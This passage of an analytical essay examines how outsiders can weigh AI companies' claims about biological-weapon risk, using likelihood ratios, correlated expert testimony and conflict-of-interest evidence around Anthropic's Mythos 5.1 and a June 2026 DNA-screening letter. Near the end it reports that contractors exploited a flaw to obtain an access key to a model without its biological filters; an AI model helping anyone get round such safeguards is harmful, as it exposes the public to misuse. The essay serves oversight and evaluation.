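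The last row matters because an institution's single verdict can hide internal disagreement. Anthropic had one of its own models review the misalignment part of the August report, and that review disclosed that senior people had disagreed about raising the risk rating. Readers could better weigh the CB-2 judgement if they knew whether it was unanimous.

A redacted example would be less useful to a lay reader, who could not judge how hard the question was, but a virologist at another institution could judge it and tell journalists what she thought.

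### The standard of proof for reassurance

Companies have given false reassurances about other products. McCaslin and colleagues mention the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying heart data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. A reassurance can also be wrong without anyone intending to mislead. After Anthropic found that its biological filters had not been running on contractors' conversations, it raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low.

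It is tempting to conclude that reassurance needs stronger proof than alarm, since a missed danger could kill many people and a false alarm mostly wastes money. That runs together what to believe and what to do. The stakes belong in the decision:

take the precaution if probability of danger × harm it would prevent > cost of the precaution

Suppose a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, and a safeguard that does 50 units of harm would prevent it. The safeguard is worth having whenever the disaster is more than 5 percent likely. An outsider who puts the chance at 10 percent, as in the middle row of the earlier table, should keep the safeguard even though she thinks the company's reassurance is probably right. If the only safeguard did 300 units of harm, for example by stopping useful medical research, she should do without it. The 1,000 units already account for the high stakes, so someone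 who also refuses to let the reassurance lower her estimate because the stakes are high counts them twice.

A reassurance also calls for more evidence than a warning because it is harder to show that a model can't do something than that it can. One good demonstration can prove an ability, but to rule one out, testers have to search widely, and they may miss it because they prompted the model badly. Anthropic says that getting the most scientific help out of its models is difficult and error-prone even for experienced researchers. That is mildly comforting, since attackers would have the same trouble, but an expert's low rating of a model may partly reflect the expert's own difficulty in using it.

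How much reassurance is needed before a release also depends on whether the company can add restrictions later. Anthropic runs Mythos 5.1 on computers it controls and can tighten the filters if a later test goes badly. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, usually cannot take them back. The same test results would therefore justify a release like Anthropic's more readily than publishing the weights.

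## Warnings that many experts share

Anthropic reached its verdict on Mythos 5.1 by itself, but some claims about AI and biology have many backers. On 4 June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter to Congress about synthetic DNA and the possible misuse of AI. In July, Axios reported that almost all the AI leaders it had asked in private named a killer pathogen as their greatest worry. Ten experts who have each run their own test provide much more evidence than ten who have read about the same test, so these two stories alone don't show that the experts have settled the matter.

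### The June letter

According to GEN, a biotechnology magazine, the letter was organised by two policy groups, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). FAI published the text as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The signatories wanted a law requiring sellers of synthetic DNA, and makers of the machines that produce it, to check orders for dangerous sequences and verify their customers. Sellers would also have to keep records. *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2026) describes a similar proposal that Senator Tom Cotton had introduced in January.

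The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, or NSCEB (2026), counted 69 signatories in the week of publication. Eleven came from five large AI companies or the OpenAI Foundation, and eight came from three companies that make synthetic DNA. Many of the others were biologists, former officials or heads of policy organisations, although the NSCEB called the signatories "AI and national security leaders". More than 50 people added their names later.

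The signatories cited one finding about AI, that models now outperform virologists with doctorates on questions in their own specialities, which matches the published result of the Virology Capabilities Test. The signatories called the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed", but saw a real possibility that AI would erode the knowledge barriers that have held attackers back. They also wrote that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI".

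Someone who thinks AI adds little to the danger could still sign, because scientists and governments have worried about mail-order DNA for decades. Suppose a biosecurity expert would sign 80 percent of the time if AI gave novices substantial help towards a weapon, and 60 percent of the time if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 1.33, so an outsider who put the chance of substantial help at 20 percent should raise it to only 25 percent after seeing the signature. Sayash Kapoor, co-author of the sceptical book *AI Snake Oil*, also signed. His signature strengthens the case for screening, but it is little evidence that he has become alarmed about AI.

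The DNA companies also had a commercial reason to sign. Many of the largest already pay for screening voluntarily, and a law would impose the same cost on rivals that don't screen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) attributes some of the policy's political momentum to industry support, but also lists regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules for their own benefit, as a challenge.

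Journalists described AI's role in the threat with more certainty than the letter's signatories did. In Fortune, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) wrote that the chief executives wanted safeguards against a threat "their own technology has helped create", but the signatories had left open how much AI had contributed so far.

### The private fears of AI leaders

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* does not name or count the leaders who told its reporters which AI risk worried them most. Someone who puts the chance of an engineered pandemic at one in a thousand might still name it, because so many people would die. Axios calls the scenario plausible but not likely. The article describes a state-sponsored or well-resourced attacker creating a new pathogen, whereas much of the public debate is about novices using known ones. The leaders may not all have had the same danger in mind.

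Axios backed up its story with the June letter and with *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 AI experts. On average, those who rated the danger from weapons and cyberattacks gave it a 21 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030, or 12 percent if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions. These figures are weak evidence about biological weapons, because the category also includes computer viruses and autonomous weapons, and $100 billion in financial losses would count as a catastrophe even if nobody died. Fewer than 272 people produced the estimates, since the experts rated only risks within their own expertise.

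The survey also asked all the experts to choose their three main concerns, and only 26.8 percent included weapons and cyberattacks. That was the most common choice, but it is far fewer than "almost all". The two groups answered different questions, so the survey does not refute Axios, but it does suggest that the leaders of AI companies agree with one another more than AI experts in general do.

### Combining witnesses

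Suppose an outsider gives a claim a 20 percent chance, and three witnesses each give a warning with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the witnesses are independent, meaning their errors have no common cause, the outsider can multiply the ratios. The prior odds of 0.25 become 0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75, or a probability of about 87 percent. If the second and third witnesses only repeat the first, they would say the same thing whether the claim were true or false. Their ratios are 1, so only the first warning raises the probability, to about 43 percent.

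Most groups of experts fall somewhere between these extremes. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how many independent experts a group with correlated errors is worth:

equivalent number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Here n is the number of experts and r is the correlation between any two experts' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If each expert's estimate has an error variance of v, the average of m independent estimates has a variance of v / m. With correlated errors, the average of n estimates has a variance of v(1 + (n − 1)r) / n, because the errors cancel out less. Setting the two variances equal and solving for m gives the formula.

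Ten experts with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8, independent experts. Adding more experts never raises this number above 1 / r, where r is the correlation, so the limit here is 2. The table assumes that each expert's warning alone would have a likelihood ratio of 3 and that the outsider starts with a probability of 20 percent. The combined ratio is 3 raised to the power of the equivalent number of independent experts.

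| Correlation (r) | Ten experts are worth | Belief after ten | 69 experts are worth | Belief after 69 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Over 99.9% | 69 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 99% | 8.8 | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 65% | 2.0 | 69% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 49% | 1.2 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 43% | 1 | 43% |

The outsider's guess about how correlated the experts are matters far more than the number of experts. If the correlation is 0.5, another 59 experts raise the outsider's belief by about four percentage points. If it is 0.1, agreement among the first ten is already nearly conclusive.

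The calculation assumes that the experts are equally accurate, that every pair has the same known correlation, and that their errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. The last assumption is the most doubtful here, because the experts may all overrate how much good written advice helps in a laboratory, and their errors would then not centre on zero. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) shows that averaging more opinions does not reduce a shared bias of this kind.

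Nobody seems to have measured how correlated the errors of experts on AI and biology are. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* collects figures from other fields, including 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. For staff at *Time* magazine who forecast its advertising pages, the average correlation was 0.60. Some of these figures may compare the experts' judgments rather than their errors, and good experts' judgments agree partly because they are right, so the correlation of errors could be lower. Even so, 0.5 is not an extreme guess.

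If the outsider has no idea how the sources are related, one cautious approach is to count only one of them. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023) prove in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* that this gives the best guaranteed result when there are two possible states of the world and two possible actions. That guarantee is for the worst possible correlation between sources, so an outsider who thinks the worst case unlikely can reasonably give the other sources some weight.

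### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet proved a theorem in 1785 that is the best-known argument for trusting a view because many people share it. If each juror is more likely than not to be right, and the jurors err independently, a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. A juror who is right 75 percent of the time, whichever answer is true, has a likelihood ratio of 0.75 / 0.25 = 3, like the witnesses above. A majority of three such jurors is right 84 percent of the time, and a majority of 11 is right 97 percent of the time.

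Correlation between advisers weakens this result considerably. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) describes simulated panels of 14 advisers, each right 70 percent of the time. If the advisers were independent, all 14 would be wrong on about one question in 20 million. In the simulations, a score determined whether each adviser was right. All 14 were wrong on about one question in 2,000 when the correlation between their scores was 0.2, and on about one in 66 when it was 0.5.

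Fourteen independent advisers of this quality would also all be right less than 1 percent of the time. Near-unanimity on a hard question is therefore a little suspicious. The question may be easier than it looks, the experts may share a source, or whoever collected their opinions may have asked a like-minded group.

### Shared tests, contractors and funders

Broomell and Budescu treat an expert's opinion as a weighted average of clues plus random error. In their model, the correlation between experts depends most on how closely the clues are related. Experts also agree more when they weight the clues similarly, as people with the same training tend to do. An outsider should therefore ask what each expert has read or tested, as well as where they work.

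Much of the public argument draws on the same test. Christine Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, signed the June letter and the next day published her own statement, which repeated the comparison between AI and virologists. Her statement shows that she found the result persuasive, but it contains no new result.

If three companies report high scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, outsiders have independent evidence about three models, but it all comes from one test. If the test's questions are a poor guide to danger, all three findings will mislead in the same way. The scores may not even be comparable. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection used only the 107 of the test's 279 questions that didn't need images.

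Contractors can create a similar problem. Gryphon Scientific worked with Anthropic and RAND, and also helped OpenAI design the tasks for its 2024 trial. If its staff misjudged which steps are hardest for an attacker, all three apparently separate organisations could have repeated the mistake. SecureBio, which helped create the Virology Capabilities Test, also tests models for developers, and its executive director later signed the June letter.

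Shared funders and shared reading are harder to assess. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) summarises a meeting of more than 50 experts in June 2025. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, paid for the event. One of its staff wrote one of the three background papers that participants received beforehand, and the federation's staff wrote the other two. People who have just read the same three papers are likely to overlook the same things, though that doesn't make their conclusions wrong.

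The experts in the survey by Saeri and colleagues saw one another's answers between rounds and could change their own. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (2014) cites research in which seeing other people's predictions made a group's answers more alike and sometimes less accurate. Saeri and colleagues kept the answers anonymous to reduce the pressure to conform, and the exchange may have corrected some misunderstandings. The final agreement is still weaker evidence than the same agreement would have been before the experts saw one another's answers.

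An outsider can also count the same person twice. David Relman, Kevin Esvelt, Tom Inglesby and Andrew Weber all signed the June letter, and all four appear in the news stories discussed in earlier sections. Someone who has already weighed Relman's account of a chatbot should not count his signature as a warning from another person.

### Following citations to their source

The essay *Propaganda or Science*, posted on an internet forum in November 2023, shows how to trace such dependence. It follows the citations on biological risk in a Centre for the Governance of AI policy paper that argued some highly capable models might be too dangerous to release openly. The paper cited an experiment in which students without graduate training in science asked chatbots how to cause a pandemic. The experiment had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it could not show whether the chatbots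 made any difference.

The paper also cited a statement from a biosecurity meeting and an overview of possible misuse, both of which referred to the same experiment. Two more of its sources, Anthropic's blog post about its red teaming and a news story about Amodei's Senate testimony, described a single unpublished study. Much of the support from these five sources therefore rested on one experiment without a control group and one study that outsiders could not inspect.

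The essay also reported that a single charity, Open Philanthropy, had funded most of the organisations in this chain. Its author suspected that the charity wanted research to support a conclusion it had already reached, but acknowledged that the charity might have asked an honest question and received badly designed studies. Either would produce correlated errors. The author mainly objected that none of the cited research, apart from Anthropic's secret study, could have found that open models were safe.

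Commenters defended the policy paper. One pointed to a footnote stating that the paper did not claim existing models were already too risky. Another agreed that the field lacked controlled experiments, but thought the essay understated how many people a biological attack could kill. These are fair objections to the essay's tone and some of its conclusions, but they add no sources to the citation chain.

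Researchers have since filled much of the gap with trials that compared people who had AI with people who had only the internet. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues could have found a large benefit and did not, so research in this field can produce reassuring results. But the one AI finding in the June 2026 letter compares models with virologists, not people who have AI with people who don't. It has the same weakness that the essay criticised in 2023, although the signatories called the overall picture mixed.

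One news report can also be based on another. In September 2026 Chivers (2026) summarised a Financial Times article for Semafor under the headline *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism*. His summary quotes a researcher at Google DeepMind and an AI safety expert without naming either, and a reader of both articles would have heard from the same two people twice.

The Iraqi defector known as Curveball is the classic case of one source being mistaken for many. While living in Germany, he claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, a story he admitted in 2011 that he had made up. German intelligence passed his claims to the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which circulated almost 100 reports based on them. When Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the claim to the United Nations in February 2003, he cited three other sources, but the Defense Intelligence Agency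 had already warned that one of them was a fabricator. A presidential commission concluded in 2005 that the intelligence agencies had relied almost entirely on Curveball. German officials had largely kept Americans from questioning him, so the analysts who repeated his story could do little to check it.

### When repetition adds weight

Goldman held that if people's opinions depend entirely on one another, a listener should give them no more weight together than one of them alone. In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady agrees that counting the experts on each side is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it relies on an illegitimate assumption. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey has argued that people can depend on a shared source and still use their own judgement about whether to trust it.

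A second expert who relies on the first one's evidence can still add weight if she would have noticed a mistake and said so. Suppose she catches some errors, so that she would endorse a true claim 95 percent of the time and a false one 60 percent of the time. Her endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, and an outsider who was 43 percent confident after hearing the first expert should move to about 54 percent. A third expert who checked the evidence equally well, without relying on the second, would raise that to about 65 percent, compared with the 87 percent that three independent witnesses would justify.

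The scientists who signed the June letter meet this condition fairly well for the claim about virologists, because the test result was public and several of them work on viruses. They are less able to check private results. The five leading AI executives may each know their own company's secret evidence, so together they could draw on as many as five partly separate bodies of evidence, but they probably cannot inspect one another's. Altman, for example, would have had little chance of noticing an error in Anthropic's private tests, and his signature does not make those tests more reliable. The four other signatories from OpenAI or its foundation also do not add four more sets of tests.

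An outsider also needs to know how many people refused to sign. Sixty-nine signatures would mean more if the organisers had approached 75 people than if they had approached 700. But some people may have refused for reasons unrelated to the evidence, such as a dislike of new regulation.

### Dissenters and different methods

An expert with a different kind of evidence can be worth more than several who share the same kind. Broomell and Budescu describe earlier work in which Robin Hogarth showed that adding an expert who lowers a group's average correlation can help more than adding the most accurate expert available. The same applies to dissent. Suppose ten experts with a correlation of 0.5 give a warning, and two others, independent of them and of each other, disagree with equal force. The ten are worth only 1.8 independent experts, slightly fewer than the two who disagree, so an outsider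 who started at 20 percent should end up at about 17 percent.

An institution whose research casts doubt on a warning may also publish research that supports it. RAND's 2024 trial found no significant benefit from AI in planning an attack. In December 2025 RAND published *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, in which Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that models from 2024 could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon. They judged the models' guidance accurate in long conversations about making a virus. They also describe a Norwegian extremist who managed difficult chemistry for a bomb. An outsider should weigh these as two pieces of research with different methods, and not ask which side RAND is on, because the trial tested whether people did better with a model than without one, while Brent and McKelvey used the conversations to assess whether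 the models' advice was right.

Like Jia and colleagues, Brent and McKelvey doubt that the need for tacit knowledge is much of a safeguard. If they are right, ten sceptics who all cite tacit knowledge share one argument and could all be wrong together. The trial by Hong and colleagues is better evidence than another sceptic's opinion because it tested whether novices could do the laboratory work.

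The US National Academies used a different method for their March 2025 report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. An expert committee reviewed the research on AI tools for biological design and concluded that the tools of the time could help design simple structures such as toxins but could not design an entirely new virus. It also concluded that anyone who designed something harmful would still have to make it in a laboratory. The committee was more independent of AI companies than most participants in this debate, because it was not selling an AI model and did not depend on the companies' private tests. But it focused more on specialised design tools than on chatbots, so its findings are more reassuring about the new pathogen that Axios described than about a novice with a known one.

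Part of that reassurance soon needed revising. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that they had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of these viruses worked. These viruses cannot infect people and are much simpler than most that cause human disease, so the result does not show that AI can design a virus capable of causing a pandemic. But anyone who cites the committee in late 2026 is relying on an assessment of older tools.

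Old evidence can mislead both people who believe the warnings and people who doubt them. A participant at the 2025 roundtable pointed out that some of the research then shaping policy was published in 2024 and tested models from 2022. The Federation of American Scientists advised policymakers against overconfidence in either direction, since a model's impressive answers may not lead to real-world ability and today's obstacles may not last. The roundtable participants still broadly agreed on several defences, including DNA screening. Agreement on a policy can be more stable than agreement on a risk, because people can support the same precaution for unrelated reasons.

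The organisers of a future letter could make the experts' agreement much more informative. Before showing anyone the text, they could ask each person to estimate the probability that AI gives novices substantial help, and to list the evidence they have examined directly. They could then publish the range of estimates, the number of people who had seen private results, and the number who were relying on the same public test, all without revealing any biological details.

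## The dispute over Anthropic's interest in its own warnings

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House "czar" for AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people to get rules that would benefit it. He was replying to Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had shared an essay about being "deeply afraid" of AI's direction, according to Lee (2025), in *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reports that Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he thought was damaging startups.

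Sacks's charge applies to warnings about biological weapons, though he did not single them out. If warnings help its business, Anthropic might issue them whether or not the danger is real. Critics think the company can gain from rules that burden its rivals, a reputation for safety, and the impression that a model so dangerous must be very powerful.

### Rules that burden rivals

Safety rules can favour large companies because part of the cost of complying is fixed. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that by August 2026 Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. If complying with a law cost every developer $10 million a year, Anthropic would spend about 0.015 percent of its revenue on it, while a startup with revenue of $50 million would spend 20 percent. Axios makes a similar point about OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which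 already employ the lawyers and security teams they would need to comply.

Clark called the attack "perplexing", and Dario Amodei answered it a week later in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). He pointed out that SB 53, a California law Anthropic had supported, exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. He added that harming startups made no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers.

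This is a good answer about startups and SB 53, but it does not cover rivals of Anthropic's own size. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it wrote that it already published its safety policy and test results, that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar practices, and that the law would now hold all of them to that standard. The law therefore required little change from Anthropic and made it harder for a competitor to save money by dropping those practices. A company that cared only about safety would also have supported the bill, so Anthropic's support reveals little about its motives.

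Anthropic's proposals for federal law are more informative. In a June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) argued that complying with federal rules should not protect a company from claims under state law. A company writing rules for its own benefit would normally ask for that protection.

Sacks has a stronger case on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies selling access to closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. Biological warnings are especially useful to these companies because people who download a model can run it without the developer's filters. After its five biological cases, Anthropic recommended identity checks and special access for trusted users, which work only if a company controls who uses the model. These measures suit Anthropic's business, but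 a company would also recommend them if the danger were real.

In July 2026 Nvidia's chief executive led an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. Google and OpenAI signed it, and Anthropic was the only leading AI developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amodei replied that the company had never called for banning open models, and described the less capable ones as "a public good". Google and OpenAI also depend on selling closed models, so that interest alone cannot explain why Anthropic declined.

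The charge of self-interest is weakest for the policies most clearly about biology. The costs of the screening law that AI executives supported in June 2026 would fall on companies that sell synthetic DNA, which do not compete with Anthropic.

Some critics accuse Anthropic of the opposite. A summary on *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a page of the Effective Altruism Forum, says Anthropic's leaders lobbied to "kill and water down regulation". Both charges could be true if they concern different bills. Outsiders can check the charges without secret evidence by reading the bills and the company's letters about them.

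### Reputation and the impression of power

After Anthropic held back a model because of its hacking abilities, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, said the decision "serves their 'safety first' image". In remarks reproduced by the institute, she argued that presenting the decision as a public service "simply obscures experts' abilities to independently validate their claims". Henry Ajder, an AI adviser quoted alongside her, disagreed and thought the claims appeared substantial.

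Khlaaf also named the evidence she wanted, including a comparison with existing security tools and the rate of false positives. Anthropic could have supplied both without explaining its motives or publishing any flaws. In biology, the equivalent evidence would be the results of a comparison group that had only the internet, and the number of wrong answers the model gave.

She criticized a filter meant to stop Claude from helping with nuclear weapons because it makes the model seem powerful. AI Now Institute's *Anthropic has a plan* reports that she called the company's promise a magic trick and "security theater". She reasoned that if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the filter has nothing to protect, but its existence suggests that the model has dangerous knowledge. This argument is weaker for biology, because the published virology tests show that models have real knowledge for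 the filters to block.

Anthropic also faces criticism from people who share its fears. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns of AI catastrophes, joined a public statement against the company's safety branding. The center's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) accuses Anthropic of recklessly trying to build AI that improves itself. These critics and Khlaaf both think Anthropic's reputation for safety is undeserved, but for nearly opposite reasons. Neither criticism implies that Anthropic's biological findings are false.

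OpenAI faces the same suspicion. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that both companies seemed to want to win public favour and set their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026).

### The interests of everyone else

Anthropic's critics have interests too, as do the groups that might settle the dispute.

| Group | What it gains if the danger looks large | What it gains if the danger looks small |
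|---|---|---|
| Closed-model developers | Rules that burden open rivals, a reputation for safety, an impression of power | Easier sales, fewer restrictions, less legal risk |
| Open-model developers and chip makers | Little | Freedom to release models, more demand for chips |
| Investors | Protection from competitors, if they own shares in a large developer | Less public opposition, more startups to invest in |
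| Paid evaluators | More demand for testing | Repeat business from developers who want good results |
| Biosecurity charities and their funders | Donations, influence, support for existing programmes | Little |
| Governments | Budgets and powers for security agencies | Economic growth, an advantage over other countries |

Sacks is both a venture capitalist and an official, so he belongs in two rows. Anthropic's June framework discusses licensing evaluators, which would bring them more work. The Future of Life Institute, a charity, announced in February 2026 that it would spend up to $8 million on advertisements for AI regulation, according to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026). Sharing a funder can also make charities more likely to make the same errors.

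Some interests are not financial. Someone who has spent 20 years preparing for pandemics may be slow to accept that a new threat is minor, and an institute that criticises powerful technology companies may be slow to believe one that is telling the truth.

Anthropic's structure makes its interests harder to judge. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares, says the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit. The founders will hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, so they can act on a sincere fear even when doing so costs investors money. But people who founded a company because of a fear are also likely to find evidence for it.

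Almost everyone has a stake, so pointing one out rarely settles anything. The table is more useful for finding those who speak against their own interests, such as an open-model developer that reports that its model helps novices, or a biosecurity charity that publishes a trial in which AI made no difference.

### Whether judging motives is a fallacy

Logic textbooks call rejecting an argument because of who makes it a fallacy. Amodei argues that open-weight models are harder to keep safe because a developer cannot withdraw them after release. Anyone can check that reasoning, and Anthropic's revenue does not affect whether it is correct. Sacks's claim that a federal agency for AI would leave models waiting in long queues for approval can be judged the same way. Kahn answers it on the merits, observing that San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them.

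Testimony differs from argument because the listener has to rely on the speaker. If Anthropic says that a private trial found significant uplift, outsiders cannot examine the trial, so they must ask how likely the company would be to say this if it were untrue. The answer depends partly on the company's interests. Courts make the same distinction. They let a lawyer question a witness about money she stands to gain, and the jury may discount her account as a result, but it should not reject the lawyer's closing argument just because the lawyer was paid to make it.

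*Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, asks for "a modicum of skepticism" about Amodei's motives because he has so much invested in AI. That skepticism is reasonable for claims about private tests. But it would be a fallacy to use it to dismiss the published trials, most of which other people ran, or to conclude that the danger does not exist.

### How much to discount

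An interest weakens a warning only if it raises the chance of a warning when the danger is absent, relative to the chance when the danger is real. The table uses the running example, in which the outsider starts at 20 percent. It shows several ways an interest might change the witness's figures, which are all invented.

| Effect of the interest | Warns if true | Warns if false | Ratio | Belief afterwards |
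|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 43% |
| Halves all warnings | 0.45 | 0.15 | 3 | 43% |
| Doubles false warnings | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 27% |
| Produces the warning equally often either way | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 20% |
| Makes warnings costly, especially false ones | 0.6 | 0.1 | 6 | 60% |

Doubling the chance of a false warning from 0.3 to 0.6 cuts the likelihood ratio from 3 to 1.5 and lowers the outsider's final estimate from about 43 percent to about 27 percent. The original 0.3 already allowed for some self-interest, so this discount is right only for someone who thinks that allowance was too small.

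In the fourth row the warning provides no evidence, so the outsider's belief in the claim stays at 20 percent. A sceptic who lowers their estimate below 20 percent because Anthropic profits from alarm is mistaken, unless the company would be more likely to warn when there was no danger than when there was.

### Measured effects of interest

Nobody seems to have measured how far commercial interest distorts statements about AI and biological weapons, but medical researchers have studied a similar problem for decades. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, combined 75 papers comparing drug and device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies funded in other ways. The sponsored studies reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often (95 percent confidence interval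 1.19 to 1.37) and reached favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51).

Ordinary checks of study quality did not explain the difference. The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most checks and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received the treatment. However, their conclusions matched their own results less often. Part of the difference may be innocent, because companies may have sponsored trials of products they had good reason to expect would work. But they may also have compared their products with weak alternatives.

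In the running example, the witness gave 18 true warnings and 24 false ones. If interest multiplied the number of warnings by 1.34 and every extra one was false, about 56 warnings would include the same 18 true ones. The outsider would then put the chance that a warning is true at 32 percent. An effect as large as the medical one would therefore justify a noticeable discount, but a smaller one than the fall to 27 percent.

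That figure is only a rough guide, because a drug company nearly always wants its product to look effective, while an AI company's wishes are less clear. The mismatch between results and conclusions probably carries over better to AI tests. Readers can compare a drug trial's conclusion with its data, but they often get only the conclusion of a secret test. They should trust a plain result, such as how many people completed a task, more than a word such as "significant". Careful test design does not remove the concern, since the sponsored drug studies were often well designed.

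Disclosing a conflict of interest can make advice worse. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005). Volunteers saw a jar of coins briefly from a distance, then estimated the coins' value with help from advisers who could examine the jar up close. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate, and others when it was high.

Advisers paid for accuracy suggested $16.48 on average. Those paid for high estimates suggested $20.16 when the volunteers did not know about the payment and $24.16 when they did. Volunteers who knew gave estimates averaging $18.14, compared with $16.81 for those who did not. They discounted the advice more, but not enough to offset the increase in the advisers' suggestions, and they earned less. Cain and colleagues suggested that disclosure made advisers feel freer to exaggerate and gave them a reason to exaggerate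 more, to offset the discount they expected.

The jar experiment is a fair model of secret evidence because only the adviser could inspect the jar closely. But the advisers risked little by exaggerating, while Anthropic speaks in public repeatedly and can lose its reputation, so the experiment is better evidence about listeners than about companies. An outsider who reads that Anthropic has money at stake will probably discount its warning too little if the company has exaggerated to compensate. It helps to decide how much to discount the warning before reading it, so that an alarming figure cannot influence the decision. An outsider can also look for sacrifices by the company, which are harder to fake than disclosure.

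### Statements against interest

US courts usually exclude second-hand statements, but they make an exception for some statements that would have harmed the speaker. The exception applies when the speaker is unavailable to testify and a reasonable person would have made the statement only if they believed it. The same reasoning suits secret evidence, since outsiders cannot properly question the claimant about it either. Speakers are unlikely to make a statement that hurts them if it is false, as in the last row of the table above.

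Besides the conversations that ran without biological filters, Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 risk report that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an access key for models outside their assigned work. The Next Web reports that the key gave access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks without the filters that block biological requests. Anthropic had little reason to invent this. However, it learned of the problem from an outside tip, so disclosing the lapse may have been safer than letting someone else reveal it. The admission is still strong evidence that the lapse happened, though not that the model could help someone make a weapon.

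It is harder to say whether a warning about biological weapons goes against Anthropic's interest. Sacks thinks warnings help the company by bringing regulation. The investor Gavin Baker argued on the podcast Sacks co-hosts that Amodei's warnings have turned the public against AI and made business harder for the whole industry. If Baker is right, the warnings hurt Anthropic and deserve extra weight. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the company told investors its position on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

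Amodei's reply to Baker weakens this defence. Kahn reports that Amodei said warnings from AI leaders were not the main cause of the public's negative view, which he attributed to a crisis of trust. If he is right, the warnings hurt his company less than Baker thinks, so they are less clearly against its interest.

Anthropic also has a financial interest in reassuring investors. Mowshowitz, who read the share filing closely, thought the company was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" for investors and trying to sound like a normal company. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the same filing warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says that misuse in biology could do even greater harm than AI-assisted cyberattacks. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reports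 that both companies issued warnings and launched their most powerful models within the same two weeks.

The most profitable message for a company like Anthropic may be that its model would be dangerous without safeguards but is safe with them. Outsiders should therefore not treat either the alarming claim or the reassuring one as an admission against the company's interest. They should give more weight to statements that don't fit this pattern, such as an admission that a safeguard failed, that a new model gives novices no more help than the last one, or that a rival's open model is no more dangerous than Claude.

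An outsider who cannot tell whether Anthropic's interest encourages or discourages warnings can average the two possibilities. Suppose it is equally likely that interest doubles the company's false warnings (0.9 and 0.6 in the table) or discourages it from warning (0.6 and 0.1). Anthropic would then warn 75 percent of the time if the danger were real and 35 percent of the time if it were not. The ratio is about 2.1, which raises the outsider's estimated probability of the danger being real from 20 to 35 percent. In this example, uncertainty about the company's motives reduces the weight of the warning but leaves much of it.

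### The June 2026 order against Claude Fable 5

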